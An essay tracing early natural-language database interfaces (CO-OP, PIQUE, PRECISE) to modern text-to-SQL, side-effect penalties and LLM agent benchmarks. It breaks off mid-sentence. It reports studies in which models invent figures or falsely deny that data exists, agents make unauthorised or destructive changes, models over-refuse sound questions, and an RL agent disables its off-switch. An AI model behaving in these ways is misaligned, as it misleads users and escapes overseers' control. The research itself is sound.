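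A false assumption in a question is sometimes harmless. In Kaplan's session, the user asks who "the contact" at NASA Headquarters is, although each project has its own contact. CO-OP does not point out the mistake, but it prints the whole list, so the user can see that there are several contacts.

A single number doesn't show that the question rested on a false assumption. Suppose CIS500 ran only in the autumn of 1977, and a dean who thinks it also ran in the spring asks how many students failed it that year. The program answers "six". If the course ran twice the year before and 12 students failed, the dean may conclude that the teaching has improved.

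Negative questions can have the same problem. One of Cheikes's examples is "Who doesn't sponsor projects in the oceanography area?" If the database had no oceanography projects, every sponsor would qualify, and the user would get a long, useless list. CO-OP paraphrased each question before answering it, and its paraphrase of this one included "Assuming that there are projects that are in the oceanography area". That makes the assumption explicit, but a user who already believes it will agree with it.

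Kaplan had started the research known as cooperative answering. Some of it let programs check more of the beliefs implied by a user's question. Cheikes describes a system by Mays that compared a question with the schema before running it. If the schema did not allow students to teach, the system would reject "Which students teach courses?" without searching the data. Motro proposed broadening a question that had found nothing. If no female programmers work on a project, the program checks whether any programmers do. Motro argued that a user may well expect an empty answer to the narrow question, but not to the broader one.

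At the University of Maryland, Gal and Minker used integrity constraints, rules the data must always obey. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems* describes how Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues extended that work in a system called CARMIN. If a user asked who was both a mother and a father, the program could explain that the question conflicted with the rule that nobody is both male and female. CARMIN could also loosen a failed request. If it could not mail an invitation to 34 Cherry Lane, it could look for other ways to reach whoever lived there.

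Constraints can also help when the answer is not empty. In another example that Cheikes takes from Gal, a user asks how many courses Jones teaches, and the program replies that Jones teaches only in Ancient History and has four courses this semester. A user who thought that Jones also taught elsewhere would notice the mistake. But this works only if somebody has written the rule about Jones into the database. Cheikes was sceptical of the field as a whole, arguing that researchers had built separate programs for separate kinds of helpful reply and that their theories could not be combined into one cooperative system.

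### Whose mistake is an empty result?

CO-OP treats an empty result as a sign that the user may be mistaken, whereas several recent text-to-SQL systems treat it as a sign that the language model has written a bad query. The system in *MCI-SQL* (2026) responds to an empty result by telling the model that its filters may be too strict and that it should try looser matching. The system in *SDE-SQL* (2025) is closer to CO-OP because it extracts smaller queries from one that found nothing and runs them to see which are empty. But its instructions to the model already call the original query "incorrect", and the model uses the results to rewrite that query.

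*Memo-SQL* (2026) criticises a related evaluation practice. A rival system chose among several candidate queries by majority vote, but discarded any that returned an empty result. This is safe only if a correct query always returns something. For the CIS500 question, the rule would discard the correct query and keep any wrong one that returned names.

These designers have a reason to suspect the query. If the database stores the course as "CIS 500", with a space, a search for "CIS500" finds nothing even though the course ran. CO-OP's method would then produce a false correction.

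*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this danger in commercial web services that language models use as tools. In one people-search service, a search for "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The service did not recognise "vice_president", so the same search with that term returned zero results, with no error message. The study gave 12 models ordinary tasks that led to failures of this kind and followed each model through to its final reply. The models noticed the problem in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that something did not exist when it did, and in another 12% they invented a figure.

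The researchers were able to prevent the failure by listing the accepted terms in the service's machine-readable description. The models had used a wrong term in all 88 attempts when given only examples, but did so in none of the 89 attempts with the full list. Before a program corrects its user after an empty result, it has to confirm that its query used the database's own vocabulary.

### Do language models object to false premises?

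A language model has far more world knowledge than CO-OP, so it could in principle notice a false belief before running any query. In *PremiseSQL*, the largest test of this on databases, Lin, Li and colleagues (October 2026) took 1,800 sound questions from two standard text-to-SQL collections and made a flawed version of each, usually by having a language model rewrite the question. A second model and then human reviewers checked these rewrites. The flaws included contradictions, requests for information not in the schema, missing conditions and ambiguous wording.

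Sixteen models received all 3,600 questions under three different instructions. One simply told them to write SQL. Another warned that the question might contain errors. The third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for half of them. The averages were:

| Instruction | Flaws detected | Sound questions for which models wrote SQL | Sound questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
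| Write SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% | 71.3% |
| The question may contain errors | 67.2% | 90.3% | 65.2% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% | 39.9% |

(The last column covers the 1,726 sound questions for which Lin and colleagues had a reliable reference result.)

Without a warning, even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, detected only 49.2% of the flaws. A warning more than doubled the average detection rate but lowered the rate of correct answers by about six percentage points. The third instruction mostly made the models reject everything. Under it, Qwen3.5-397B detected 96.8% of the flaws but wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was least affected by the false claim and wrote SQL for 94.1% of the sound questions.

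Models sometimes noticed a flaw but did not act on it. One request asked how many serious allergies a patient had, but the database recorded allergies without their severity. GPT-5.4 pointed this out, then counted all the patient's allergies anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not object, and searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe".

Detection rates varied widely by type of flaw. With the warning, models detected 97% of questions that contradicted themselves, such as a request for an episode that had both won and lost the same award, and 92% of questions that conflicted with the schema. Gal and Mays had to build special machinery for roughly these cases. But the models detected only 24% of ambiguous questions, where nothing in the wording is false or impossible.

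PremiseSQL does not test the case Kaplan studied, in which a question fits the schema but asks about something missing from the data. Lin and colleagues class "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" as a sound question because a valid query exists, whether or not the database has a row for Roma. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to write the query because Roma did not appear in the data it had seen, and the benchmark counted this as an error. The refusal was also premature by Kaplan's standard, because the model had seen only sample rows. CO-OP would have run the query and, if the result was empty, checked whether the database contained Roma at all. PremiseSQL scores the SQL and the model's explanation, so it cannot show what a model would tell the user after an empty result.

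Tests outside databases suggest that models often go along with a false premise. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models available in December 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim. Models that reasoned before answering were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall than the same models without reasoning, but still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. At the strongest phrasing, the failure rate was 37% to 70%.

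The form of the request may also matter. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) embeds 300 false premises in routine tasks, such as summarising the educational philosophy of Stanford University's current president, Elon Musk. It reports that models are less likely to correct false premises in such requests, even when they have the relevant knowledge.

An obvious remedy is to check the beliefs behind a question separately, as CO-OP did. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a method that translates the question into logic, retrieves related facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and asks a language model whether the question contains a false presupposition. But Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods on four collections of questions and found that those which caught more false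 presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. They traced the problem to the fact-checking step. In their most favourable setting, Gemini 3 Flash searched the web to check presuppositions that the researchers had supplied. It rejected 94% of the false ones but accepted only 76% of the true ones, and only 31% of the true ones in questions about cancer.

Such a checker can do more harm than good, because most questions rest on true beliefs. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13. If each question had one presupposition to check, even in the most favourable setting, the checker would catch about 12 of the 13 false ones but wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. When the researchers weighted their results by this 13% share, simply asking the model to answer the question worked best.

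CO-OP's task was easier. It checked whether there were any linguistics courses by querying the same database it used to answer the question. As long as it had matched the user's words to the right data, it could not wrongly reject a true belief about what the database contained. It also looked for a false belief only when the user's question returned no results, so it never interrupted a user who got results.

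## PIQUE: carrying out an ambiguous change

When a program misreads a question, the user can rephrase it and ask again, because the database hasn't changed. When the program misreads a request to change the data, the wrong values stay in the tables until somebody notices, and other users' queries can return them too.

After CO-OP, Kaplan worked with James Davidson at Stanford University on ambiguous requests to change a database. *Interpreting Natural Language Database Updates* (Kaplan and Davidson, 1981) presented a pilot program, and *Natural Language Access to Data Bases* (Davidson and Kaplan, 1983) described a fuller prototype called PIQUE, for "Program for Interpretation of Query/Update in English". Few interfaces of the time let people change data in ordinary language.

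### One request, two changes

The way a user refers to something rarely affects the answer to a question. Suppose Dr Smith teaches CS100 and is the youngest assistant professor. A user who asks for the salary of "Dr Smith", "the instructor of CS100" or "the youngest assistant professor" gets the same figure. But a user who says "Change the instructor of CS100 to Dr Jones" is asking for a new teacher, while one who says "Change Dr Smith to Dr Jones" could be correcting a name.

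Even a single wording can allow several changes. Davidson and Kaplan's main example uses two tables:

| Employee | Salary | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30 | Inventory |
| White | 35 | Marketing |
| Brown | 25 | Sales |
| Smith | 25 | Sales |
| Pullum | 25 | Sales |

| Department | Manager |
|---|---|
| Sales | Jones |
| Marketing | Baker |
| Inventory | Fisher |

A user types "List the employees and their managers". The program joins two tables on the department column and prints a list of employees paired with managers, including Brown with Jones. The user may not know that the program used departments to match them. The user then types "Change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker".

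The database has no stored value for Brown's manager, so the program has to change something else. It can make Baker the manager of Sales:

```
UPDATE departments SET manager = 'Baker'
WHERE department = 'Sales'
```

Or it can transfer Brown to Marketing, which Baker already manages:

```
UPDATE employees SET department = 'Marketing'
WHERE employee = 'Brown'
```

The user's list would then look like this:

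| Employee | Manager before | If Baker takes over Sales | If Brown moves to Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Fisher | Fisher | Fisher |
| White | Baker | Baker | Baker |
| Brown | Jones | Baker | Baker |
| Smith | Jones | **Baker** | Jones |
| Pullum | Jones | **Baker** | Jones |

Both changes give Brown the right manager, but putting Baker in charge of Sales also moves Smith and Pullum. Davidson and Kaplan imagine a program that does this and replies "Done". The user asks for the average salary of Jones's employees and gets $0, then asks who they are and gets an empty list. The user sees what happened only after listing everybody again.

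### The view-update problem

Database researchers call this the view-update problem. A view is a table that a program computes from the stored tables, like the list of employees and managers. Let D be the stored database, F the computation that produces the view, and u the edit the user wants to make to the view. The program cannot edit the view directly, so it looks for a new database D′ whose view is the one the user asked for:

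F(D′) = u(F(D))

Moving Brown to Marketing satisfies this equation exactly. Putting Baker in charge of Sales carries out the literal request but also changes two other rows, so it does not satisfy the equation.

A query only needs F, which gives one view for each database. A change requires working backwards from a view to a database, and F discards information (here, the departments), so a view may correspond to several databases or to none. Davidson and Kaplan therefore expected three problems. A request is impossible if rules the user cannot see forbid every way of carrying it out. It is ambiguous if there are several ways, and pathological if every way has side effects the user did not expect.

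PIQUE deals with a request in four phases: it infers the user's view, generates candidate changes, ranks them, and then acts, asks or explains.

### Finding the candidates

PIQUE infers the view from the user's questions. If a user has asked about employees and managers, the view contains only those two. The program needs the department column to connect them, but leaves it out of the view because the user never mentioned it. PIQUE keeps the views from earlier in the conversation and matches each new request to the most recent view that fits. If none fits, it builds a view from the request alone.

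This method can underestimate what the user knows but should not overestimate it. Davidson and Kaplan preferred a program that was "pedantic, rather than mysterious", and PIQUE's explanations refer only to things the user has already mentioned or seen.

The second phase has to limit the possibilities, because a program could satisfy almost any request by inventing records. PIQUE considers only changes along the path that the user's phrase takes through the tables. Suppose a ship called Totor lies in dock 12 in Naples, and no other ship is in the port. Three phrases pick out the same ship, but they allow different changes:

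| Request | Rename the ship | Bring another ship into the dock | Assign another dock to Naples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Totor to Pequod | Yes | No | No |
| Change the ship in dock 12 to Pequod | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change the ship in Naples to Pequod | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column makes no sense, since docks do not move. But the grammar of the request doesn't rule it out, so PIQUE leaves that to the ranking.

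### The nearest possible database

The ranking uses an idea from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 book *Counterfactuals* discusses sentences such as "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." Lewis argued that we should judge such a sentence by imagining a world where kangaroos have no tails and that otherwise differs from ours as little as possible. The kangaroos in that world do not use crutches, since that would be an unnecessary difference, but their tracks in the sand are different, since it would be inconsistent for tailless animals to leave the old ones.

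Davidson and Kaplan treat a request for a change as a sentence of this kind joined to a command. If Baker were Brown's manager, how would the database differ? The program should bring about the nearest database in which that is true. PIQUE sorts the candidates into four classes, from worst to best:

1. Changes that violate a rule of the database, such as "no two employees have the same number".
2. Changes that the schema marks as unlikely, such as moving a dock.
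3. Changes with side effects on the user's current view.
4. Changes with no such side effects.

PIQUE never makes a change from the lowest class, but it will make an unlikely one if nothing better is available. If another ship is already called Pequod and names must be unique, renaming Totor would break that rule, and moving a dock is unlikely. PIQUE would then bring the existing Pequod into dock 12.

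PIQUE separates the top two classes by the side effects that each type of change could have in any state of the database. Each employee works in one department, so editing an employee's row can change only that person's manager in the view, while editing a department's row can change the managers of many employees. Moving Brown is therefore the better candidate, and PIQUE can determine this from the schema without searching the data.

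The shortcut can make PIQUE carry out the wrong change. Suppose Brown were the only person in Sales. Both changes would then produce the same list of employees and managers, yet PIQUE would still transfer Brown. If the user wanted to record that Baker had taken over Sales from Jones, the transfer would instead leave the department with no employees.

### When PIQUE asks

PIQUE carries out the best candidate if there is one. If every candidate breaks a rule, it explains why. In one transcript, a user who has listed the employees in Sales asks to change Smith's number to 103. PIQUE refuses because Adams already has that number, and adds that Adams works in Inventory. Without that detail the user might wonder why no Adams appeared on the list.

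If the ranking produces a tie, PIQUE asks. Davidson and Kaplan's example uses a larger version of the database, in which departments belong to divisions and vice presidents run the divisions:

| Division | Departments | Vice presidents |
|---|---|---|
| I | Sales, Inventory | Lasker |
| II | Marketing, Advertising | Kline, Hannan |

The user asks which vice presidents are in charge of which departments, then types "Replace Lasker with Kline as VP in charge of the Sales dept". PIQUE finds two ways to make this change. It can replace Lasker with Kline as vice president of Division I, which also puts Kline in charge of Inventory. Or it can move Sales to Division II, which puts Hannan in charge of Sales alongside Kline. Both have side effects on the user's view, and PIQUE has no basis for ranking one as worse.

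PIQUE assumes that the user knows nothing about divisions, so it describes each option by its visible effects. One option will replace "Lasker, Inventory" with "Kline, Inventory", and the other will add "Hannan, Sales". If the user can't choose, PIQUE abandons the request.

The question is easy to understand, but it leaves out most of the consequences of each answer. The first option leaves Lasker without a division, and the second moves a whole department into another part of the company. A user who sees no harm in Hannan appearing beside Sales might unknowingly agree to a reorganisation. Codd's restatements in Rendezvous could mislead a careless reader, but here even a careful reader lacks the relevant fact.

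### Brown's new department

PIQUE moves Brown to Marketing without asking the user, because the move has no side effects on the view. The user never mentioned Brown's department and cannot see it in the list. In the larger database, Sales is in San Francisco and Marketing is in Los Angeles. After a request about Brown's manager, the tables now place Brown in another city as well, under Kline and Hannan instead of Lasker.

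The transfer may be what the user wanted, since people often get a new manager by changing departments. But the user may have meant that Brown should stay in Sales and report to Baker. The database cannot record that without an extra department, and PIQUE's options do not include adding one. In that case, the request is impossible as the user meant it, and PIQUE makes a different change without telling the user. It must report side effects, but it counts only changes to the user's view.

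The equation F(D′) = u(F(D)) has the same gap, because it doesn't constrain anything that F leaves out. PIQUE's nearest database is the one that differs least in the columns the user has been looking at, whereas Lewis's nearest world differs least from ours overall.

Davidson and Kaplan evaluate PIQUE's coverage, portability, efficiency and correctness, but do not discuss Brown's transfer. They describe its coverage of English as "quite limited", with relative clauses, conjunctions and the passive voice working only in simple cases, if at all. The only changes PIQUE can make are deletions and replacements. They report no user trials and no error rate.

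They accept that no program can infer every intention correctly. "Change Brown's manager" might mean that the company has fired Brown and Baker has hired someone else with the same name. In such cases, they write, the best a program can probably do is give the user enough feedback to discover the error. They also admit a "definite risk" that PIQUE will act inappropriately or miss a better option, because it has so little knowledge of its subject.

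But they also say that they emphasize side effects to make the program's actions visible to the user and prevent unexpected effects. Their main example shows that the opposite can happen. If PIQUE had wrongly put Baker in charge of Sales, the user would have seen three new managers the next time they listed everybody. If it wrongly transfers Brown, the list looks exactly as the user expected. When a program favors changes with no visible side effects, its mistakes will tend to be the ones that are hardest to notice.

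Kaplan and Davidson's 1981 paper comes closer to the problem. They say they want to disturb other views of the database, which might include a payroll clerk's list of staff by department, as little as possible. Yet their ranking treats changes outside the user's own view as less "severe". They say that the rules come from intuition and that there is no obvious reason to think them optimal or complete.

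A small fix would have been to show the user the change before making it. PIQUE already had a precise description of the change, which the demonstration version printed for readers. Telling the user "this will move Brown from Sales to Marketing" would introduce a concept outside the view, which Davidson and Kaplan wanted to avoid, but it would also let the user object.

### Penalties for side effects

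AI safety researchers have worked on a similar problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no incentive to avoid side effects. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

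total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

The number β sets how cautious the agent is. With a suitable value, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette when that is its task, because it would get no reward otherwise.

The designer has to choose the baseline, and the obvious choices go wrong. In one simulated test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, some agents took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change from that state. Another option is to compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. With that baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would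 have broken if the agent had done nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures with stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. They note that this baseline also fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Designers therefore still have to choose a baseline. The side-effect penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) needs one too, and it also uses stepwise inaction.

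The designer must also choose how to measure distance. Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. Pushing a box into a corner scores worse than pushing it along a wall, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

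Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalise any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty = Σ |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for one auxiliary goal, and the sum runs over all the goals. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoided being switched off would become better able to pursue nearly any goal. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their small grid worlds. They say their agents avoid side effects without anyone specifying what counts as one. However, an agent that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch in one test.

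### What counts as a side effect

In these terms, PIQUE's baseline is the database before the request, which is safe because nothing else changes while PIQUE makes its one change. PIQUE's distance measure is the set of unrequested changes that could appear in the user's view. PIQUE and the penalty methods both start from a request or reward that leaves too much unspecified, and both prefer the option that causes the least disturbance. Both also aim to avoid having to write down everything that matters in each new setting.

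PIQUE measures disturbance by what a particular person has been looking at, while relative reachability and attainable utility measure it by what the agent could still do afterwards. Those two penalties are therefore better at detecting lasting damage, but they are of little use in the Brown example. Another write can undo either change to Brown's manager, so no state of the database becomes unreachable. The version of relative reachability that penalises only irreversible changes would give both changes a penalty of zero.

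Attainable utility would register both changes, but the choice between them would depend on the auxiliary goals. A goal of keeping Brown in Sales counts against the transfer, and a goal of keeping Smith under Jones counts against Baker's appointment. Random goals work in the grid worlds because a box stuck in a corner obstructs many of them. Neither change to the company database obstructs much, so random goals give no good reason to choose one over the other. A person would choose using their knowledge of which facts about employees matter to the company.

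Turner and colleagues' method needs no list of side effects, but the designer still decides what the description of a state includes, which goals to sample and how heavily to penalise changes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, trace the field's open problems to design decisions of this kind. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines side effects through the agent's ability to carry out future tasks, but leaves the choice of those tasks to later work. If one of those tasks were paying staff by department, Brown's transfer would matter a good deal.

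*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its model of the room does not include the rug. PIQUE's case is odder because the program has the department column and edits it, but ranks the edits by a measure that leaves that column out. Knowing more about the world would have helped the agent, but PIQUE needed a different account of what the user cares about.

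Zhang, Durfee and Singh reverse the default in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They argue that a trustworthy agent should change only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted, and they work out which others it should ask about. Under this rule, a program would have to ask before changing Brown's department or the manager of Sales. The rule catches the hidden transfer, but it requires a question whenever the user's words don't match the stored columns.

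### Agents that write to shared systems

Language-model agents now send emails, edit files and administer servers. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects at the evaluation stage. One exception is Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which adapts attainable utility preservation to such agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, though somebody still has to choose what the overseers look for.

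Hidden changes like Brown's transfer are easy to provoke. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four models 150 programming tasks, each with one automatic test for the requested result and another for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if somebody reruns it. An agent met that requirement by emptying the source file. On average, the models completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm, so a check on the requested result can miss the damage. The researchers built the collection from tasks on which other models had already caused harm, so these figures do not measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

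Server administration has a distinction similar to PIQUE's between editing an employee and editing a department. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on 69 kinds of maintenance task, each worded in 32 ways. Across groups of tasks involving a single object, such as a branch of code, agents went beyond the proper scope in 14% to 38% of runs. For tasks involving settings that many services share, such as traffic routing, the rates were 60% and 77%. A routing rule is like a row in the department table because other things depend on it.

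The agents in that study asked more questions as the description of the target became vaguer, but the danger of a mistake had little effect on whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared system. PIQUE's decision to ask didn't depend on the stakes either, only on whether there was a tie in the ranking. This matters more when the change is a deletion that nobody can reverse.

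*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines side effects more strictly. Each of its 201 office tasks comes with a list of authorised changes, and any other change counts as a violation, apart from bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read. If a request is ambiguous, the list is empty, so the agent must ask before it changes anything. PIQUE would fail this test on Brown whichever change it made.

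Eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs overall and in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous requests, although they had been instructed to ask in such cases. The overall rate falls to 13.3% if extra changes to an object the user had authorised do not count, and to 7.6% if only changes visible outside the workspace count. Three people judged 106 of the possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. In one task, the agent had to answer a customer's complaint. Four of the 11 models also added a comment to the complaint's internal record. The benchmark counts this as a violation, but some employers might expect it.

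The researchers also told three models to stop and ask before sending anything outside the workspace or changing anything the user had not named. On a harder subset of the tasks, this cut GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorised changes from 18.3% to 5.2%, but the share of runs that met the user's goal fell from 95.7% to 79.1%. Part of that drop occurred because the test has no simulated user to answer the agent's questions. In an office, somebody could have replied "yes, go ahead", though the question would have interrupted them.

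## PRECISE: answering only what is provably understood

PIQUE acted whenever one candidate change ranked above the rest. Twenty years later, a group at the University of Washington built PRECISE, a database interface with a stricter rule. It answers only if it can match the words of a question to the database in exactly one way. In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) argued that a program can admit that it does not understand a question, but that it will lose its users' trust if it misreads one and gives a wrong answer. They compared a program that sometimes misreads questions to a computer mouse that usually responds properly to a click but now and then sends the user to a random place.

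### Semantically tractable questions

PRECISE drops words such as "the" and "a" and sorts the others by what they match in the database. In a question about jobs, "Unix" matches a stored value, "system" matches a column called Platform, and "jobs" matches a table. "What" counts as a value word because it stands for the value the user wants. A lexicon lists everything in the database that each word can match, and a parser works out which words belong together.

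Popescu and colleagues call a question semantically tractable if it contains a question word such as "what", does not repeat itself, and has at least one valid matching. A matching is valid when it meets these conditions:

- Every word or set phrase matches one thing in the database, and no two match the same thing.
- Every column word pairs with a value word that the parser attaches to it and that can occur in that column.
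- Every other value word belongs to a column that the question does not name, and no two values share a column.
- Every table word attaches to a value word or column word that fits that table.

PRECISE also handled some questions outside this simplified definition, such as "What river does not traverse the state with the smallest population?"

### Matching words by maximum flow

PRECISE finds the valid matchings by solving a maximum-flow problem, which means finding the most that can pass through a network of pipes with limited capacity. One unit of flow starts at each value word. It passes through a stored value that the word could mean, then through that value's column, and leaves by one of two exits, one for columns named in the question and one for columns left out. Each column can carry only one unit, so if every unit gets through, every value word has been matched to a value in a different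 column.

Take the question "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" and a jobs table with columns for description, company and platform. "HP" could be a company or a platform, but "Unix" can only be a platform. If "HP" takes the platform column, "Unix" is stuck and only two of the three units get through. If "HP" takes the company column, all three do:

```
what --> Description = ?  --> Description --> column not named
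HP   --> Company = HP     --> Company     --> column not named
Unix --> Platform = Unix  --> Platform    --> column named ("system")
```

The parser attaches "HP" to "jobs" and "Unix" to "system", which agrees with this result. The question has one valid matching, so PRECISE writes the query and answers.

The question "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?" has two readings. "Systems analyst" can be a job title, or "systems" can be an area of work and "analyst" the title. A job with the title "analyst" in the systems area would appear only under the second reading. PRECISE finds both matchings, checks that they lead to different queries, and asks the user to choose.

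PRECISE refuses to answer "What are some of the neighborhoods of Chicago?" and asks for a paraphrase, because the lexicon for the geography database does not contain "neighborhood". It also refuses a question about the population density of major US cities, because the database records density only for states.

### What the guarantee covers

Popescu and colleagues prove that PRECISE is sound and complete for every semantically tractable question, given a lexicon and a set of attachments between words. It returns only valid matchings (soundness) and all of them (completeness), so it cannot miss a second reading that the lexicon allows. PRECISE also identifies and rejects questions that are not tractable.

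The proof takes the lexicon as given, so the theorem holds even if the lexicon is incomplete. PRECISE builds the lexicon automatically from the names in the database and adds synonyms from WordNet, a general-purpose lexical database, so that "need experience" matches a column called Required Experience. If a word is missing altogether, PRECISE just refuses the question. A missing sense of a known word is more dangerous. If the lexicon did not list "systems" as an area of work, PRECISE would find a single matching for the question about systems analysts and answer it without asking the user to clarify.

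The proof also assumes the attachments are correct, although they come from a parser that makes mistakes. In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues used PRECISE's semantic rules and light retraining of the parser to overcome its errors. *PRECISE on ATIS* (Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues, 2004) reports an accuracy of 93.8% on ATIS, a standard collection of questions about flights.

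The original tests used three databases and several hundred questions that university students had asked. An expert had written the correct SQL for each.

| Database | Questions PRECISE answered | Errors among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 97% | None |
| Jobs | 88% | None |
| Geography | 77.5% | None |

Popescu and colleagues then collected 70 new questions for each database from graduate students. PRECISE again made no errors, while the precision of a rival interface trained on examples fell by an average of 5.6%. The rival and a Microsoft product, English Query, both ignored parts of a question that they could not parse and answered the rest. To avoid errors, PRECISE left more than a fifth of the geography questions unanswered. On two of the three databases, it answered less than the 90% of questions that Johnson had thought users would demand in the 1980s.

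### Tractable but meant otherwise

Even when a question has exactly one valid matching, the user may have meant something else. HP made computers that ran Unix, so someone who asks for "HP jobs on a Unix system" might want to work with HP machines at any company. PRECISE rules this reading out because "HP" and "Unix" would have to share the platform column. It lists jobs at HP instead, misinterpreting the request without warning the user, even though every condition of the proof is met.

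*A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Affolter, Stockinger and Bernstein, 2019) recommends a similar procedure for interfaces in general: find the possible interpretations, discard those that do not fit the data, and let the user choose if several remain. This works well for "all cinemas in cities with love seats", since only cinemas have love seats. But suppose a database records parking only for cinemas. For "all cinemas in cities with parking lots", the procedure would then keep only the interpretation in which the cinemas have the parking lots, and a driver who wanted to park anywhere in town and walk would get the wrong list. What the database's designer chose to record is little evidence of what this driver wants.

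Popescu and colleagues think it reasonable to believe that PRECISE's queries captured what the students meant, because the queries were the same as those the expert had written by hand. This is good evidence against gross misreadings, but the expert had only the wording to go on and would probably have picked the obvious reading even when a student had another in mind. A direct test would ask people to state their meaning before they saw any query, as the PleaSQLarify study did. The risk that PRECISE and the expert both missed a student's meaning was probably small with these three databases, which cover familiar subjects and leave few ways to misread a plain question. The risk grows with the number of columns that could plausibly hold what a word refers to.

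### Scoring systems that can decline

Language models accept nearly any wording and have no lexicon that anyone could prove a theorem about, so developers who want them to abstain have to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Ordinary text-to-SQL tests discourage abstaining because they score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, introduced a test with a penalty, c, for mistakes:

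| What the system does | Score |
|---|---|
| Writes correct SQL | 1 |
| Declines a question that the database cannot answer | 1 |
| Declines a question that the database can answer | 0 |
| Writes wrong SQL, or any SQL for an unanswerable question | −c |

Half the test questions were unanswerable. One asked for the average "attendance capacity" of an orchestra's shows, but the database recorded only attendance, not capacity. A system built on OpenAI's models averaged the attendance instead and returned 1326.4, a believable number that didn't answer the question.

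The average score depends heavily on c. The table shows average scores, as percentages, for the flight questions, where GPT-3.5 wrote the SQL and GPT-4o did the checking. In the last column, c equals the number of test questions, so one mistake outweighs everything else.

| Method | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Check the question, then write SQL | 88.9 | −2.5 | about −8,600 |
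| Check the question, write SQL, then check the SQL | 54.5 | 51.4 | −245.5 |

The extra check nearly eliminated the mistakes, but with it the system correctly answered only 9% of the answerable questions, compared with 79% without it. Lee and colleagues tried 14 methods on four sets of questions. At c = 10, only two of the 56 results scored better than declining every question, and one of those came from a system that answered a single question and declined all the others.

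Systems did much better when their developers could train them on one hospital database. The questions in EHRSQL, which are about electronic health records, come from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest with 1,167 test questions, 20% of them unanswerable. At c = 10, seven of the eight teams beat the score of 20 that a system would get by declining every question. The winners scored 88.17 with no penalty and 81.32 at c = 10. These scores mean that they made eight mistakes and declined about 130 questions they could have answered. The runners-up let their system answer only when three models agreed, and made nine mistakes. With c equal to the number of questions, every team scored far below zero.

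Neither test provides much evidence about ambiguity. TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions on the grounds that finding out what the user means takes a conversation. The hospital poll gave its participants examples of unsuitable questions, including ambiguous ones.

### When an answer is worth the risk

The penalty determines how sure a system should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and abstaining scores 0, so the expected score for answering is:

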